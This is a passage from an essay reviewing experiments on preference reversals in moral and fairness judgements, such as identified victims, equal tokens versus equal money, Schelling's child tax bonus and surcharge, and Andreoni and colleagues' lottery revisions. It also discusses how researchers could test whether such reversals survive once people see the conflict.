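Justifiability, or how far people think an attribute ought to count, helps to explain the difference. Hardly anyone objects to helping more people rather than fewer, so people use the numbers once comparison makes them easy to grasp. Most people don't think a name and a photograph make a patient more deserving, so they go by the numbers when identification and numbers conflict. Timing, like the number of patients, is hard to judge alone, and most people consider it a legitimate reason, so comparison gives it more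 influence.

Erlandsson infers how justifiable each feature is from the joint ratings, which risks circularity because justifiability is supposed to explain those ratings. *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2020) provides something close to an independent measure for some of the features. Participants filled in a missing number to make two projects equally attractive, such as the number of future patients that would balance 100 current ones. Among the Americans who gave a figure, 75% valued current patients more highly than future ones, and only 5% valued either sex more highly than the other. This fits the joint ratings, in which timing outweighed two patients and sex did not. The study offers no such check for identification.

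### One identified patient

The 17-to-113 vote came from an experiment about adults with COVID-19. In another experiment, about children with cancer, people chose three unidentified patients over one identified patient by 59 to 9. When the numbers of patients were equal, more people chose the identified patients, by 59 to 32 in the COVID-19 experiment and 45 to 17 in the cancer experiment. People used identification as a tiebreaker, but very few would treat two fewer patients because of it.

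In an older experiment, comparison seemed to correct a real mistake. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, asked people for real contributions to help either one child or a group of children. According to Erlandsson's summary of one of their experiments, people who read about a single identified child gave more than people who read about a group of identified children. When people saw both appeals side by side, the two received equal amounts, and when people had to choose one, they more often chose the group. Kogut and Ritov attributed the higher giving to the stronger emotions that a single identified victim evokes.

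If that result is sound, it is a good reason to compare the options side by side. An emotional response leads people to give more when they would help fewer children, and they stop doing so when they see both options together. But in Erlandsson's separate ratings, people who read about three identified patients rated the project higher than people who read about one, by 70 to 56 for the adults and 87 to 80 for the children.

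Other researchers have also had trouble finding such effects. In a companion paper, *The identified victim effect* (2005), Kogut and Ritov reported that identifying a single victim raised contributions considerably, while identifying the members of a group made essentially no difference. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect* describes a close replication, with 2,003 Americans, of one of that paper's experiments. This time, identifying a single victim did not change how much people were willing to contribute. The interaction between identification and being a single victim had an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.062 in the original and 0.00 in the replication. In *Influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making* (2015), Wiss, Andersson and colleagues asked people to allocate vaccines. In two of their three experiments, identifying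 a single recipient either made no difference or made people less willing to help.

A reversal that does not replicate needs no debiasing, so researchers who study how to remove a bias should first check that people still show it under the conditions they plan to change. Suppose a charity shows every donor two appeals at once to stop them from giving more to one child than to eight. If donors who see a single appeal don't give more to the one child, the second appeal corrects nothing and may introduce distortions of its own.

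The evidence doesn't rule out the effect. The replication with 2,003 people tested the companion experiment, which did not compare the modes of evaluation. Erlandsson's projects were imaginary, while Kogut and Ritov collected real money. In Erlandsson's separate ratings, three identified adults also scored 10 points more than three unidentified ones. But when he asked what share of an imaginary budget each project should get, both groups gave about 33%. Identifying a patient may affect how people feel about a project more than how much they would spend on it.

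### Saving everyone in a small group

The preference for helping a high proportion of those in need is better supported. *Beneficiary effects in prosocial decision making* (2023), a review by Erlandsson and four colleagues, describes an early example in which people were keener to prevent all 25 yearly deaths at one road junction than 25 of the 50,000 on the whole highway. The usual explanation is that helping a small share feels as if it makes little difference. Erlandsson found the preference in every mode when the same number of patients would be treated. In forced choice, 57 people preferred treating six out of six patients and 11 preferred treating six out of 100.

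When helping a higher proportion meant treating two fewer patients, comparison weakened the preference for the higher proportion without clearly reversing it. After the 33-to-38 vote, Erlandsson ran a second experiment, in which 22 participants chose to treat four out of five patients and 36 chose to treat six out of 100. The combined vote was 55 to 74, which could still be chance variation around an even split. So even when they saw both projects, over 40% of participants would treat two fewer patients to treat everyone, or nearly everyone, in a small group.

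The separate judgement is easier to explain away here than in the neighbour dispute. A person who reads only about the four patients may think that the project leaves nobody untreated. A person who sees both projects learns that 104 patients need treatment, and that 100 of them will go without it if she funds the first project and 98 if she funds the second. The high proportion depends on how the patients were grouped. It could still matter if treating a whole group achieved something extra, such as wiping out an infection, but nothing in the descriptions suggested that.

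Research on charities' running costs shows a similar shift. Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, found that people who saw one charity responded to how little it spent on administration. People who could compare two charities responded more to how many lives a donation would save, which is harder to evaluate for one charity alone. Most donors presumably care about overheads because they want their money to do good, so this is one of the better cases for trusting comparison.

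### Patients who are ill now

People favoured current patients over future ones more strongly when they compared the two directly. Those who rated the projects separately scored treating six patients now and six in a year almost equally, at 73 and 70 points. Side by side, the ratings were 81 and 58, and in a forced choice 67 of 68 people helped the current patients. Most people kept this preference when it meant treating four current patients rather than six future ones.

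Whether comparison improved the judgement depends on whether avoiding a year's delay is a good reason to treat two fewer people. The 2023 review reports the reasons people gave in a survey published in 1992 for saving lives now instead of later. The most common was a hope that someone would find a new solution in the meantime. The next most common was that their own friends and family were more likely to benefit from help given now.

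The hope for a new solution is a prediction about medicine. A person who holds it may care just as much about future patients but expect them to have other ways of getting well. If that is her real reason, her preference should disappear when a researcher tells her that the six patients will certainly fall ill and that no other treatment will exist by then. If she still prefers to treat the four, she either holds a considered value about present need or has some other reason, and the researcher can ask which. Erlandsson's experiment didn't include a version with this information. The prediction would also be less reliable over one year than over twenty-five.

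Comparison therefore does not always correct people's judgements. Someone who trusts it only when it moves people towards treating more patients is judging by the number of patients, and comparison adds nothing to the argument. Someone who trusts it in every case has to accept that four current patients should take priority over six future ones. That may be right, but it needs a defence other than the fact that people say so when they see both projects. The 2023 review avoids this difficulty by not calling unequal valuations of lives irrational in themselves, because whether they are irrational depends on the moral values that one applies.

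### A relative or three strangers

The choice between a relative and three strangers is the most instructive of the four because the majority preference differed between the group that rated the projects and the group that chose, even though both groups saw both projects. Of the 72 people who rated the projects side by side, 42 rated the strangers' project higher, 24 rated the relative's higher and six rated them equally. Yet 70% of those who had to choose picked the relative. If the two groups were alike, and ignoring chance variation, at least 28% of people would rate the strangers' project higher but still choose the relative.

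These people need not be contradicting themselves. If Daniel's sister is the one relative, he may think that treating three strangers is the better use of the money, and also that a brother should save his sister. In the ratings he judges how good each project is and how worthy of financing, while in the choice he says which one he would carry out. He could keep both judgements and give a reason why they differ.

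We can check that reason by asking Daniel which project a health official with no relatives among the patients should fund. If he thinks he has a special duty to his sister, he should tell the official to treat the three strangers. The 2023 review summarises research that gives this reading some support. When people explained their choices, they mentioned responsibility more often if they had helped their own group than if they had helped another. That pattern did not appear in choices about identified patients, where people who favoured the identified side were more likely to mention their emotions.

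Nationality mattered less to participants than family ties. When six Americans competed with six Poles for treatment, American participants chose the Americans by 57 to 10. When four Americans competed with six Poles, 30 participants chose the Americans and 34 chose the Poles, whereas a majority had put a family tie ahead of two extra patients.

### Prominence

Another explanation of the choices is prominence, the extra weight people give to the more important attribute when forced to choose. Paul Slovic published the first evidence for it in 1975. In one task, people compared two baseball players. One had a batting average of .273 and 26 home runs. The other batted .287, and people filled in the number of home runs that would make him equally valuable to his team. Later they chose between the two players they had matched. If they valued the players equally, their choices should have split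 about evenly. Instead they tended to choose the player with the better batting average, which they regarded as the more important statistic. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic developed the idea in 1988.

Erlandsson and colleagues applied the same method to patients. Swedish students matched pairs of projects by stating how many patients would make the two equally good, and 150 of them chose between the projects they had matched at least a month later. In a second study, 435 Americans did both tasks in one sitting. Of the 281 Americans who had valued current patients more highly than future ones, 231 chose the current patients. For example, someone who had written that treating 150 future patients was as good as treating 100 current ones would typically choose to treat the 100.

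Of the 409 Americans who had said that treating 100 women and treating 100 men were equally good, 337 chose the women. When the researchers offered two identical projects in varying order, the choices split almost evenly, by 204 to 231, so random choice or a habit of taking the first project doesn't explain this result.

Erlandsson found the same pattern in 2021 without the matching task. When 75 people divided a budget between six women and six men, 63 split it equally. When 80 other people had to choose one group, 62 chose the women. A survey that used only forced choice would suggest that 78% of the public put women first, although 84% of the people who could treat the sexes equally did so. When the choice was between four women and six men, 52 people chose the men and 23 the women. Most people therefore favoured women when forced to choose between groups of equal size, but not when it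 meant helping two fewer patients, a loss most did accept to help a relative.

Erlandsson and colleagues suggest that people want to express the preference that is easiest to defend. Valuing the sexes equally is the easiest, and when the question rules that out, people choose the next easiest, which is helping women. If so, both answers may reflect less what people privately believe than what they think others will accept. The researchers add that someone who truly valued the sexes equally would choose at random. That seems too strict, because such a person still has to choose somehow and may pick the answer that is easier to defend. Choosing to help women therefore doesn't by itself show that these people value women's lives more.

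People who chose 100 current patients over 150 future ones are harder to defend in this way, because they broke the tie in favour of treating fewer patients. But they may not have been indifferent. The researchers note that the 100 in the neighbouring box could act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Someone who would really need 300 future patients to balance 100 current ones might stop at 150. Her choice would then match her view, because the 150 she wrote was too low. Anchoring can't easily explain why nearly everyone wrote exactly 100 for men and women, since the same people readily moved away from 100 when the patients differed in timing.

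One of their findings also did not replicate. In Sweden, 79% of people chose to help patients who would certainly die without treatment over patients who had a 30% chance of surviving without it. In the American study, only 46% did. The researchers offer possible reasons for the difference, including the shorter gap between the two tasks, but there is little point in asking whether the preference for avoiding certain death is a value or a bias until someone reproduces the Swedish result.

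Choosing also differs from rating in two ways, as Erlandsson acknowledges. It rules out ties, and it requires a different kind of answer. An experiment could separate the two by adding an "equally good" option to the choice, or by forbidding people to give two projects the same rating. Erlandsson and colleagues never told participants that their answers might conflict, so an experiment could also show people their earlier answers. A participant who had judged helping 150 future patients equal to helping 100 current ones, and then chosen the 100, might raise the 150, toss a coin, or keep both answers.

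## Showing people that their judgements conflict

To find out whether a reversal survives, a researcher has to make sure the person knows about it. The gentlest approach is to ask her both versions of the question and say nothing more. The researcher can also tell her afterwards that her answers conflict, or go further and ask her to change one.

Asking one person both versions can show that the reversal occurs within a person and not only between the averages of two groups, but that person may never notice it. We also need a comparison group that answers the *same* version twice, because people often change their answers even when the question stays the same. If 20% of people switch when the version changes and 15% switch when it doesn't, the change of version may explain only about 5 percentage points of the switching.

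Telling people that their judgements conflict is a direct test of whether the reversal survives. The right comparison group is people who are invited to review their answers without being told of a conflict, because some of them will change their minds too.

Asking someone to revise her conflicting judgements can show which one she holds more firmly, but only if she is free to keep both. A survey that requires people to reconcile their judgements, as some methods of valuing health do, can't show that a reversal survives.

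### Equal tokens or equal money

In *Equity Concerns are Narrowly Framed*, Exley and Kessler (2020) studied what people do when pay has two parts. Their experiments included over 3,300 people and 81,000 decisions. In the main version, 400 online workers decided how much two strangers would earn. The strangers held small tokens worth 1 cent and large tokens worth 2 cents. The researchers paid out one randomly chosen decision in real money.

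Call the strangers Ana and Ben. In one scenario, Ana starts with 140 small and 70 large tokens, worth $2.80. Ben starts with 100 small and 70 large tokens, worth $2.40. The worker has to take 80 cents from the pair, in one of three ways:

| Taken from Ana and Ben | Ana and Ben end with | Share choosing this in small tokens | Share choosing this in large tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents and 20 cents | $2.20 and $2.20 | 66% | 47% |
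| 40 cents and 40 cents | $2.40 and $2.00 | 28% | 47% |
| 20 cents and 60 cents | $2.60 and $1.80 | 6–7% | 6–7% |

The first option gives Ana and Ben equal money whichever token the worker takes. When the worker takes small tokens, it also leaves each of them with 80, so it looks fair at a glance. When the worker takes large tokens, it leaves Ana with 40 and Ben with 60, which looks unfair. Taking 20 large tokens from each would leave them with 50 each. Many workers equalized the token they were handling and left the totals unequal.

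The same people made both decisions, so at least 19% of them (66 minus 47) equalized the money in small tokens but not in large ones. Unlike the earlier bounds for the neighbour dispute, this one doesn't depend on two groups being alike.

Some of these people may have been careless, and a simpler scenario gives a rough idea of how many. When Ana and Ben started with identical tokens, 91% of workers took the same from each in small tokens, 91% did so in large tokens, and 12.5% failed to do so at least once. About 7% therefore gave different answers in the two units, although they had no reason to. Carelessness may be more common in the harder scenario, but it would have to be much more common to account for all of the 19%.

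Another scenario produces a sharper reversal. Ana still has 140 small and 70 large tokens, but Ben has 100 small and 90 large, so each has $2.80. Taking 40 cents from each keeps them equal. A worker who wants equal small tokens takes 60 small tokens from Ana and 20 from Ben, which leaves Ana with $2.20 and Ben with $2.60. A worker who wants equal large tokens takes 10 large tokens from Ana and 30 from Ben, which leaves Ana with $2.60 and Ben with $2.20. Someone who makes both choices creates a new inequality each time, first in Ben's favour and then in Ana's. No gain in total money justifies this, because the pair loses 80 cents under every option.

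In this scenario and its mirror image, workers equalized the tokens in 28% or 29% of decisions and the money in 56% to 58%. In the other 13% to 16%, they chose the option that equalized neither. If careless answers are split evenly between the two options that leave the money unequal, the attraction of equal tokens explains about 12 to 16 of the 28 or 29 percentage points. That is close to Exley and Kessler's own estimate across all the main scenarios, in which workers were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to choose an option if it equalized the tokens in question.

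This reversal doesn't seem to reflect a considered value. Both tokens turn into cash at a fixed rate, so nobody has a reason to care which cents came from which token. Exley and Kessler don't think the workers preferred equal tokens for their own sake either. They suggest that people apply their idea of fairness to the part of pay they can control because this simplifies the problem. Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, though, since taking the same amount from both people every time would have been even simpler.

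### Making the totals easier to see

If people reverse because they fail to add up the amounts, they should stop when the sums become easy. Exley and Kessler describe no version that showed each person's final total under each option on screen, which would have been the most direct test. The closest version began with a quiz. To take part, people had to give the correct value of 50 small tokens, of 100 large tokens, and of 140 small and 40 large tokens together. Of 400 recruits, 284 got all three right.

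Those who passed were still 9 to 13 points more likely to choose an option that equalized the tokens they were handling. Among the 41% of them who also passed two checks for attention, the effect was 17 to 21 points. So inability to add tokens can't be the main cause. The increase is harder to interpret, because one of the checks kept only people who always treated Ana and Ben equally when they started with the same tokens. That removed people with little interest in equality as well as people who weren't paying attention.

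Even people who know how to add may not do so in each of 26 decisions. In another version, 340 people who had passed the same quiz handed out one kind of token directly, without having to subtract anything. When Ana and Ben's holdings of the other token differed by 40 cents, 22% to 29% of people still split the tokens equally, although another option would have equalized the money. Some of them may just have liked an even split, which this version can't distinguish from a wish for equal tokens. In a separate version, making the tokens five times as valuable did not reliably change the effect.

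A different experiment did show people the missing figure. *Arbitrary Fairness in Reward and Punishments* (Evers, O'Donnell and Inbar, 2022) described two students, Brian and Max, who earned points for work. Each point was worth 50 cents to Brian and $1 to Max. Their supervisor gave Brian a bonus of 25 points, worth $12.50, and Max a bonus of 15 points, worth $15. People rated the fairness of the bonuses from −50 (extremely unfair to Brian) to 50 (extremely unfair to Max). Those who saw only the points gave an average rating of 3.4, slightly unfair to Max, while those who saw only the money gave an average of −17.6, unfair to Brian.

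Other participants saw the bonus in one unit, followed by its equivalent in the other. This narrowed the gap between the two versions. Evers and colleagues' test statistics imply that it fell from 21 points to about 8. So more than half of the gap, but not all of it, came from people not having worked out the other figure.

This experiment is useful for estimating how often errors about fairness survive an explanation, because an equal split of points is hard to defend when points can only be turned into money. However, it doesn't provide a survival rate, because its 813 participants were in four separate groups and nobody judged both versions. We therefore can't count how many people would have kept two conflicting judgements.

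Exley and Kessler's workers faced both versions, so we can estimate whether that alone helped. Half of them made the small-token decisions first, and the other half made the large-token decisions first. The effect of equal tokens was 18 to 22 points in the first set of decisions and 15 to 18 over both sets, which implies about 12 to 15 in the second set. The effect may have shrunk because some workers noticed that they had already faced the same choice with the other tokens. But by then they had also practised on 13 decisions, and some were probably bored. A group that answered the small-token questions twice would have helped to separate these explanations.

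The published version of the paper, Exley and Kessler (2024), reports the same behaviour in decisions about tax policy and workers' pay. The behaviour may be easier to defend there than with tokens, because the parts of a person's pay can matter for different reasons.

An experiment with time and money illustrates this. Instead of tokens, the recipients had money and tedious tasks, each of which was to count the zeros in a string of 15 digits. The researchers asked each decision-maker how much money a recipient should give up to avoid extra tasks, and used the answer as that decision-maker's exchange rate. When the two recipients were equally well off overall at that rate, 36% of decisions about tasks equalized the tasks, but only 19% of decisions about money equalized the money. Carelessness alone could explain the 19%, because 23% of the money decisions went to the option that equalized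 nothing.

People may therefore care about equal time for its own sake. In a separate survey of 211 people, Exley and Kessler asked about a married couple who work the same hours outside the home. Of those who answered, 83% said that the spouse who earns less should not have to do more housework. A person who has seen all the totals can still defend that view by saying that an hour of anyone's life counts the same, whatever it earns. If people kept a reversal between money and time after the conflict was clearly explained to them, that would be much better evidence that the reversal reflects a value than if they kept a reversal between small and large tokens.

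### A bonus for children or a penalty for having none

The best-known conflict of this kind in taxation comes from a classroom demonstration by the economist Thomas Schelling. He asked his students whether a tax reduction for having children should be larger for rich families than for poor ones, and they objected. He then pointed out that the same tax could be written with couples with children as the starting point and a surcharge for couples without them. When he asked whether poor childless couples should pay as large a surcharge as rich ones, the students objected to that too.

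Both objections concern the same quantity. Suppose a couple who earn $25,000 pay $3,000 in tax if they have children and $4,000 if they don't, while a couple who earn $100,000 pay $30,000 or $36,000. If we call the difference a bonus for having children, the rich couple get $6,000 and the poor couple only $1,000, which seems unfair to the poor. If we call it a surcharge for having none, the rich couple pay $6,000 extra and the poor couple only $1,000, which seems reasonable. Write *G* for the difference that children make to a couple's tax. The students' two answers amount to

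*G*(poor) ≥ *G*(rich) for the bonus, and *G*(rich) > *G*(poor) for the surcharge.

No tax schedule can satisfy both, because the bonus and the surcharge are the same *G*.

McCaffery and Baron (2003), in *Framing and Taxation*, tested whether the same person makes both demands. In their first experiment, 49 people judged 32 tax rules online, in random order. Half of the rules contained a bonus and half a surcharge, and each rule had a counterpart in the other wording that produced the same final tax bills. People rated how fair each rule was overall and whether it gave or took too much at the high or the low income.

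On average, people thought that bonuses gave too much to the rich and too little to the poor, and that surcharges took too much from the poor and too little from the rich. For couples with one earner, 19 of the 49 people showed this pattern in their judgements about children, and one showed the opposite pattern. For couples with two earners, the counts were 13 and one. For similar rules about marriage, they were 10 to three and 13 to five. Careless answers should produce the two patterns about equally often, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference in most of these comparisons. But in each comparison most people showed neither pattern, which can't be seen from the averages.

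An earlier study, Stefan Traub's 1999 survey of 219 employees of German firms, did not find Schelling's reversal, though it did find, as McCaffery and Baron did, that people preferred bonuses to surcharges in general. Traub compared different people, while McCaffery and Baron gave everyone both wordings. Seeing "bonus" on some screens and "surcharge" on others may have drawn attention to the words and made the reversal stronger, although one might expect it to be weaker when people have a chance to notice it. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies differed in other ways too.

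McCaffery and Baron's participants probably did not notice that they were judging the same tax twice. The matching rules were scattered among 32 screens, and half of the participants finished the questionnaire in 18 minutes or less. The starting tax also differed between wordings, so participants had to do arithmetic to see that the final bills were the same. The experiment shows that one person can make both judgements, but not that anyone would keep both after seeing that they conflict.

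Someone might defend both judgements by saying that a bonus is help, which should go to those who need it most, and that a surcharge is a burden, which should fall on those who can best bear it. Both principles are sensible, but she still has to explain why the name matters when every couple's bill stays the same. She could reply that a surcharge expresses disapproval of people without children. That is a reason to prefer the word "bonus", but it doesn't settle whether the difference between the bills of couples with and without children should be larger for the rich or for the poor.

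In a second experiment, with 100 people, McCaffery and Baron always displayed the final tax that four households would pay on the same total income of $50,000: unmarried or married couples, with one earner or two. One layout put unmarried and married couples in adjacent rows, and the other put one-earner and two-earner couples together. People liked a system that taxes spouses separately more when the layout drew attention to marriage, which doesn't affect the bill under that system, than when it drew attention to the number of earners. In their example, a married couple with one earner would pay $12,600 under separate taxation, and a couple with two equal earners would pay $5,600.

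Behind this result is a deeper conflict between two principles that many people hold. They want marriage to have no effect on tax, and they want married couples with the same income to pay the same. Suppose each person pays nothing on the first $10,000 and 20% on anything above it. Two unmarried people who earn $10,000 each pay nothing. A single person who earns $20,000, and whose partner earns nothing, pays $2,000. If the tax ignores marriage, the two couples will still pay different amounts after they marry. If all married couples with $20,000 must pay the same, at least one couple's tax has to change when they marry. No system whose rates rise with income can satisfy both principles. Someone who learns this has to compromise on one of them, even if she understood both perfectly and made no mistake.

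The unit used for tax also matters, as it did for Brian and Max. *Framing and Taxation* reports that people wanted the rich to bear more of the burden when they saw taxes as percentages than when they saw them in dollars. In *A paycheck half-empty or half-full?*, people divided a fixed tax bill between a higher and a lower earner, and their preferences again depended strongly on whether they worked with amounts or rates. A flat rate of 20% is the same percentage for everyone but takes five times as much money from someone who earns five times as much. *Heuristics and Biases in Thinking about Tax* uses the term "isolation effect" for judging by whatever stands out and overlooking the rest. The term would fit the token decisions equally well.

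### When people learn of the conflict

No one in these experiments was told that their answers conflicted. The nearest evidence comes from research on moral dilemmas and gambles. We can use it to help design a test, but not to infer how people treat conflicts between their own judgements of fair shares.

In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four types of change in presentation by giving the same people both versions of moral problems. Earlier studies had given the two versions to different people. The results strengthened their case that some moral judgements are unreliable. But like McCaffery and Baron's tax questions, this method shows that people give conflicting answers, not that they would defend those answers.

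Slovic and Tversky's participants, as described earlier, did not generally move towards the sure-thing principle after reading an argument against their choices between gambles. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), by contrast, many people revised their choices when shown that they conflicted with rules they had endorsed. The researchers first asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The answers could affect what people earned. The researchers also offered the opposites of the standard rules, to check that people weren't just endorsing anything that sounded official. People then chose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule that the person had endorsed, the researchers showed her the conflict and let her change the choice, give up the rule or leave both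 as they were.

Among other differences, Slovic and Tversky's participants heard an argument from someone else, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's learned that they had departed from a rule they had chosen themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method is closer to the test of a distributive reversal, in which both judgements belong to the same person. It also puts more pressure on participants, who may feel obliged to obey a rule they have endorsed.

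The method would be easy to adapt to tokens. Before making any decisions, people could say whether they want recipients to end up with equal money, equal numbers of each token, or neither. Most would probably choose equal money, and the researcher could then show them where their decisions had departed from it. The method would work less well for Schelling's taxes, because many people would endorse both larger bonuses for the poor and larger surcharges for the rich. Those rules would conflict, so people could not use a rule to decide which judgement to give up.

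### Wanting to look consistent

A person who learns that her answers conflict may change one because she now sees the matter differently or because she doesn't want to look foolish, and her revised answers don't show which. The wish not to look foolish can also affect her answers before anyone mentions a conflict, if she recognises the second question and repeats her first answer.

Social pressure can also keep people from revising their judgements. Someone who wants to seem steady may refuse to change her earlier answers, and her reversal will then survive for a reason unrelated to fairness. A researcher who sees few revisions therefore can't assume that there was no social pressure.

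How people revise their answers may give some clues about why they revised them. In the earlier case, where Ana and Ben both start with $2.80, Nadia might leave Ben 40 cents ahead in small tokens and Ana 40 cents ahead in large ones. The researcher then shows her the two results. If Nadia only wants her answers to match, she can change one of them and leave Ben ahead both times, which is consistent but no fairer than before. If she now sees that the total is what matters, she should change both answers and take 40 cents from each person.

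Schelling's case offers no such clue, because changing either answer would resolve the conflict and neither is obviously the mistake. The researcher can instead vary which answer people are allowed to revise. Suppose 100 people show the reversal. Half may change only their judgement about the bonus, half may change only their judgement about the surcharge, and anyone may change nothing. If 20 people in each half make a change, they may just be making their answers consistent by changing the one they can. If 30 people change the bonus judgement and only five change the surcharge judgement, the group probably holds the surcharge judgement more firmly. Some people would have changed their answers anyway, so the researcher should compare these figures with those from a group that reviews its answers without being told of any conflict.

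A revision made to please the researcher should also fade after the session. Several weeks later, somebody else could ask Nadia both questions again, in private and without mentioning the first session. If she goes back to equalizing tokens, she may never have changed her view, or she may have forgotten the arithmetic. If she then sees the totals again and corrects herself at once, with nobody watching for consistency, it is more likely that she forgot. She might also give consistent answers because she remembers what she said last time, so the interval should be long and the amounts should be new.

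A new case is the test people are least likely to pass by accident. Someone who has dealt with the conflict over children could then judge a bonus for marriage and a surcharge for being single, on separate screens with nothing to connect them. Nadia could judge the supervisor's bonus to Brian and Max. If she has understood that tokens matter only for the money they bring, she should ask what a point is worth to each of them. If she only compares 25 points with 15, her earlier revision probably applied just to tokens. That wouldn't prove the revision was insincere, since people often learn a principle in one setting and fail to recognise it in another.

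## When people plan to reverse themselves

A person can also reverse her judgement when she learns something new partway through a decision, and she may have planned to do so from the start.

Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a lottery in *When Fair Isn't Fair*. Two equally deserving households, A and B, will share 20 tickets, one of which will win a cash prize. Household A already holds ten red tickets, which it did nothing to earn, and you divide the ten blue ones. Most people give all ten to B, so that the households have equal chances. Now suppose you learn that the winning ticket is blue, but not which blue ticket, and you may divide the blue tickets again. Most people now give five to each household.

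Together the answers favour A, although each looks fair on its own. A gets the prize if a red ticket wins, which has a 50% chance. A blue ticket wins the other 50% of the time, and after the new division A gets the prize in half of those cases, which adds 25 percentage points. A's overall chance is therefore 75%, and B's is 25%, half of what the first division seemed to give B.

The bias towards A is smaller if A holds fewer red tickets. Suppose A holds *r* of the ten and B holds the rest. Someone who always splits the blue tickets evenly after a blue win gives A an overall chance of

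½ × *r*/10 + ½ × ½ = *r*/20 + ¼

This is 65% if A holds eight red tickets, and 50% if the households hold five each.

### Two explanations and what they predict

Perhaps people care about outcomes, in this case each household's chance of winning, but consider only the chances that remain. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a division is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is A's chance of winning, so that the value is highest when the chances are equal. Before the draw, giving B all the blue tickets makes *p* 0.5 and the value 0.25. Once blue has won, the same division makes both *p* and the value zero, so the person splits the tickets, which restores the value to 0.25. But before the draw, a plan to split them if blue wins makes *p* 0.75 and the value only 0.19.

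Economists call this time inconsistency. The person departs from her plan even though her first division already settled who would get the prize for each of the 20 possible winning tickets. If she foresees the switch, she should want to prevent it by committing herself to the first division. If someone asks her before the draw what to do if blue wins, she should repeat that division.

The other explanation is that people follow a rule of equal treatment. Andreoni and colleagues suggest a rule that equalises people's claims when they differ because of chance or other past events those people didn't control. Before the draw, this means using the blue tickets to make up for how the red ones were shared out. After a blue win, it means splitting the blue tickets evenly, because neither household is responsible for how the red tickets were shared out or for the colour of the winning ticket. A person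 who follows this rule has not changed her values when she switches. She should want to keep the chance to revise, and she should write the switch into any plan she makes before the draw.

Some people may not switch at all. Andreoni and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat that she can't divide between her children, Abby and Ben. She prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child. Abby wins the toss, and Ben points out that since his mother prefers a toss to giving Abby the treat, she should toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance. Economists call someone who sticks to the original plan in this way resolute.

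| What the person cares about | Division after a blue win | Wants to be able to revise? | Plan made before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances from now on | Five each | No, if she foresees the switch | All ten to B |
| A rule of equal treatment | Five each | Yes | Five each |
| Equal chances at the outset | All ten to B | Doesn't mind | All ten to B |

### What people did

Andreoni and colleagues ran their experiments with 702 people at a university in San Diego. The households were poor Kenyan families, and the winner in one randomly chosen decision received a real $10 donation. In each round, a computer divided ten tickets between families A and B, and the participant then divided another ten. The computer's split varied from round to round. Participants saw photographs of possible recipients but did not know which families were A and B, so they had no reason to favour either.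 Below, "red" tickets are the computer's and "blue" tickets are the participant's, to match the example.

In the four main versions, 239 people made eight decisions each. They made the last four before the draw, then returned to them one at a time and learned whether a blue ticket had won. If it had, they were unexpectedly allowed to confirm or change their division, which happened in 478 cases. The most common pattern, in 44% of these cases, was to equalize the households' overall chances first and then switch to an even split of the blue tickets. In another 17%, participants equalized the overall chances and kept their division.

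The pattern persisted with experience. People who had seen only questions set before the draw revised 68% of their divisions. Three other groups had already practised dividing tickets after a draw, and they revised 69%, 70% and 53%. In the group without this practice, the rate fell from 76% in the first round of revisions to 65% in the next, then stayed at about that level.

Most participants also cared which household got more tickets. Some could add 10 cents to the prize by moving all their tickets to the household they had given fewer, and they refused in 75% of decisions. Participants were less committed to their revisions. When others had a 10-cent incentive to return to their original division, they refused in 56% of decisions.

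Almost everyone who switched from equal overall chances to an even split said that both times they wanted to equalize the chances. Some described their reasoning about the revision as "Same as before". Nobody mentioned a tension between the two divisions.

### Who wanted to be bound

To test the explanations, Andreoni and colleagues gave 72 people four rounds with unexpected revisions, so that they could notice their own habits. In the next four rounds, after dividing the tickets, each person said whether she definitely wanted the opportunity to revise, definitely did not want it, or didn't care. People committed themselves by declining the opportunity in 41% of decisions, wanted it in 30%, and didn't care in 29%. In a later group of 79 people, the figures were 36%, 34% and 30%.

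At face value, these figures slightly favour the view that people care about outcomes and want protection from their own later choices. Andreoni and colleagues are cautious because the people who most needed protection were the least likely to choose it. Sixteen of the 72 people had revised twice in the earlier rounds, both times from equal overall chances to an even split. These 16 chose flexibility more than half the time and commitment only 17% of the time. The 14 people who had never revised chose commitment more than 65% of the time. Someone who never revises gains little from commitment beyond not having to confirm her division again, and Andreoni and colleagues think many people chose it for this reason.

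Their argument is convincing about the habitual switchers. People who chose flexibility later revised 85% of their divisions, so they evidently wanted to use it. But the wish to avoid a second screen can't explain most of the commitments, because roughly two thirds of them came from people who had revised at least once. The 14 people who never revised contributed only about 13 of the 41 percentage points.

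The appendix to the working paper by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) gives a more direct figure. In 73 decisions, a participant equalized the overall chances and then made a commitment that ruled out switching later. In 41% of those decisions, the participant had switched from equal overall chances to an even split at least once in the earlier rounds. Of the five possible results of the survival test, this looks most like settling on one of the two judgements.

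The appendix also compares people whose divisions followed one pattern throughout the last four rounds with everyone else. Andreoni and colleagues think this consistency may reflect careful thought. Consistent participants committed in 52% of decisions, compared with 29% for the others. Among those who consistently began with equal overall chances, 62% of decisions also ended that way, compared with 32% for the corresponding group in the earlier rounds, when nobody could commit. So at least some people who might otherwise have switched used the commitment to stop themselves.

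Some participants may also have stated a definite preference because they felt the researchers expected one. That could inflate both commitment and flexibility, but it doesn't explain why habitual switchers committed themselves so rarely. The group was most likely mixed. The most frequent switchers mostly wanted to be able to switch, though this finding rests on 16 people, and a sizeable minority wanted to hold themselves to their first judgement.

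### Plans made before the draw

The evidence from advance plans is stronger. Another 46 people divided their tickets before the draw, as usual. Then, before learning anything about the winner, they told the researchers how to divide the blue tickets if a blue one won. Everyone had to give an instruction.

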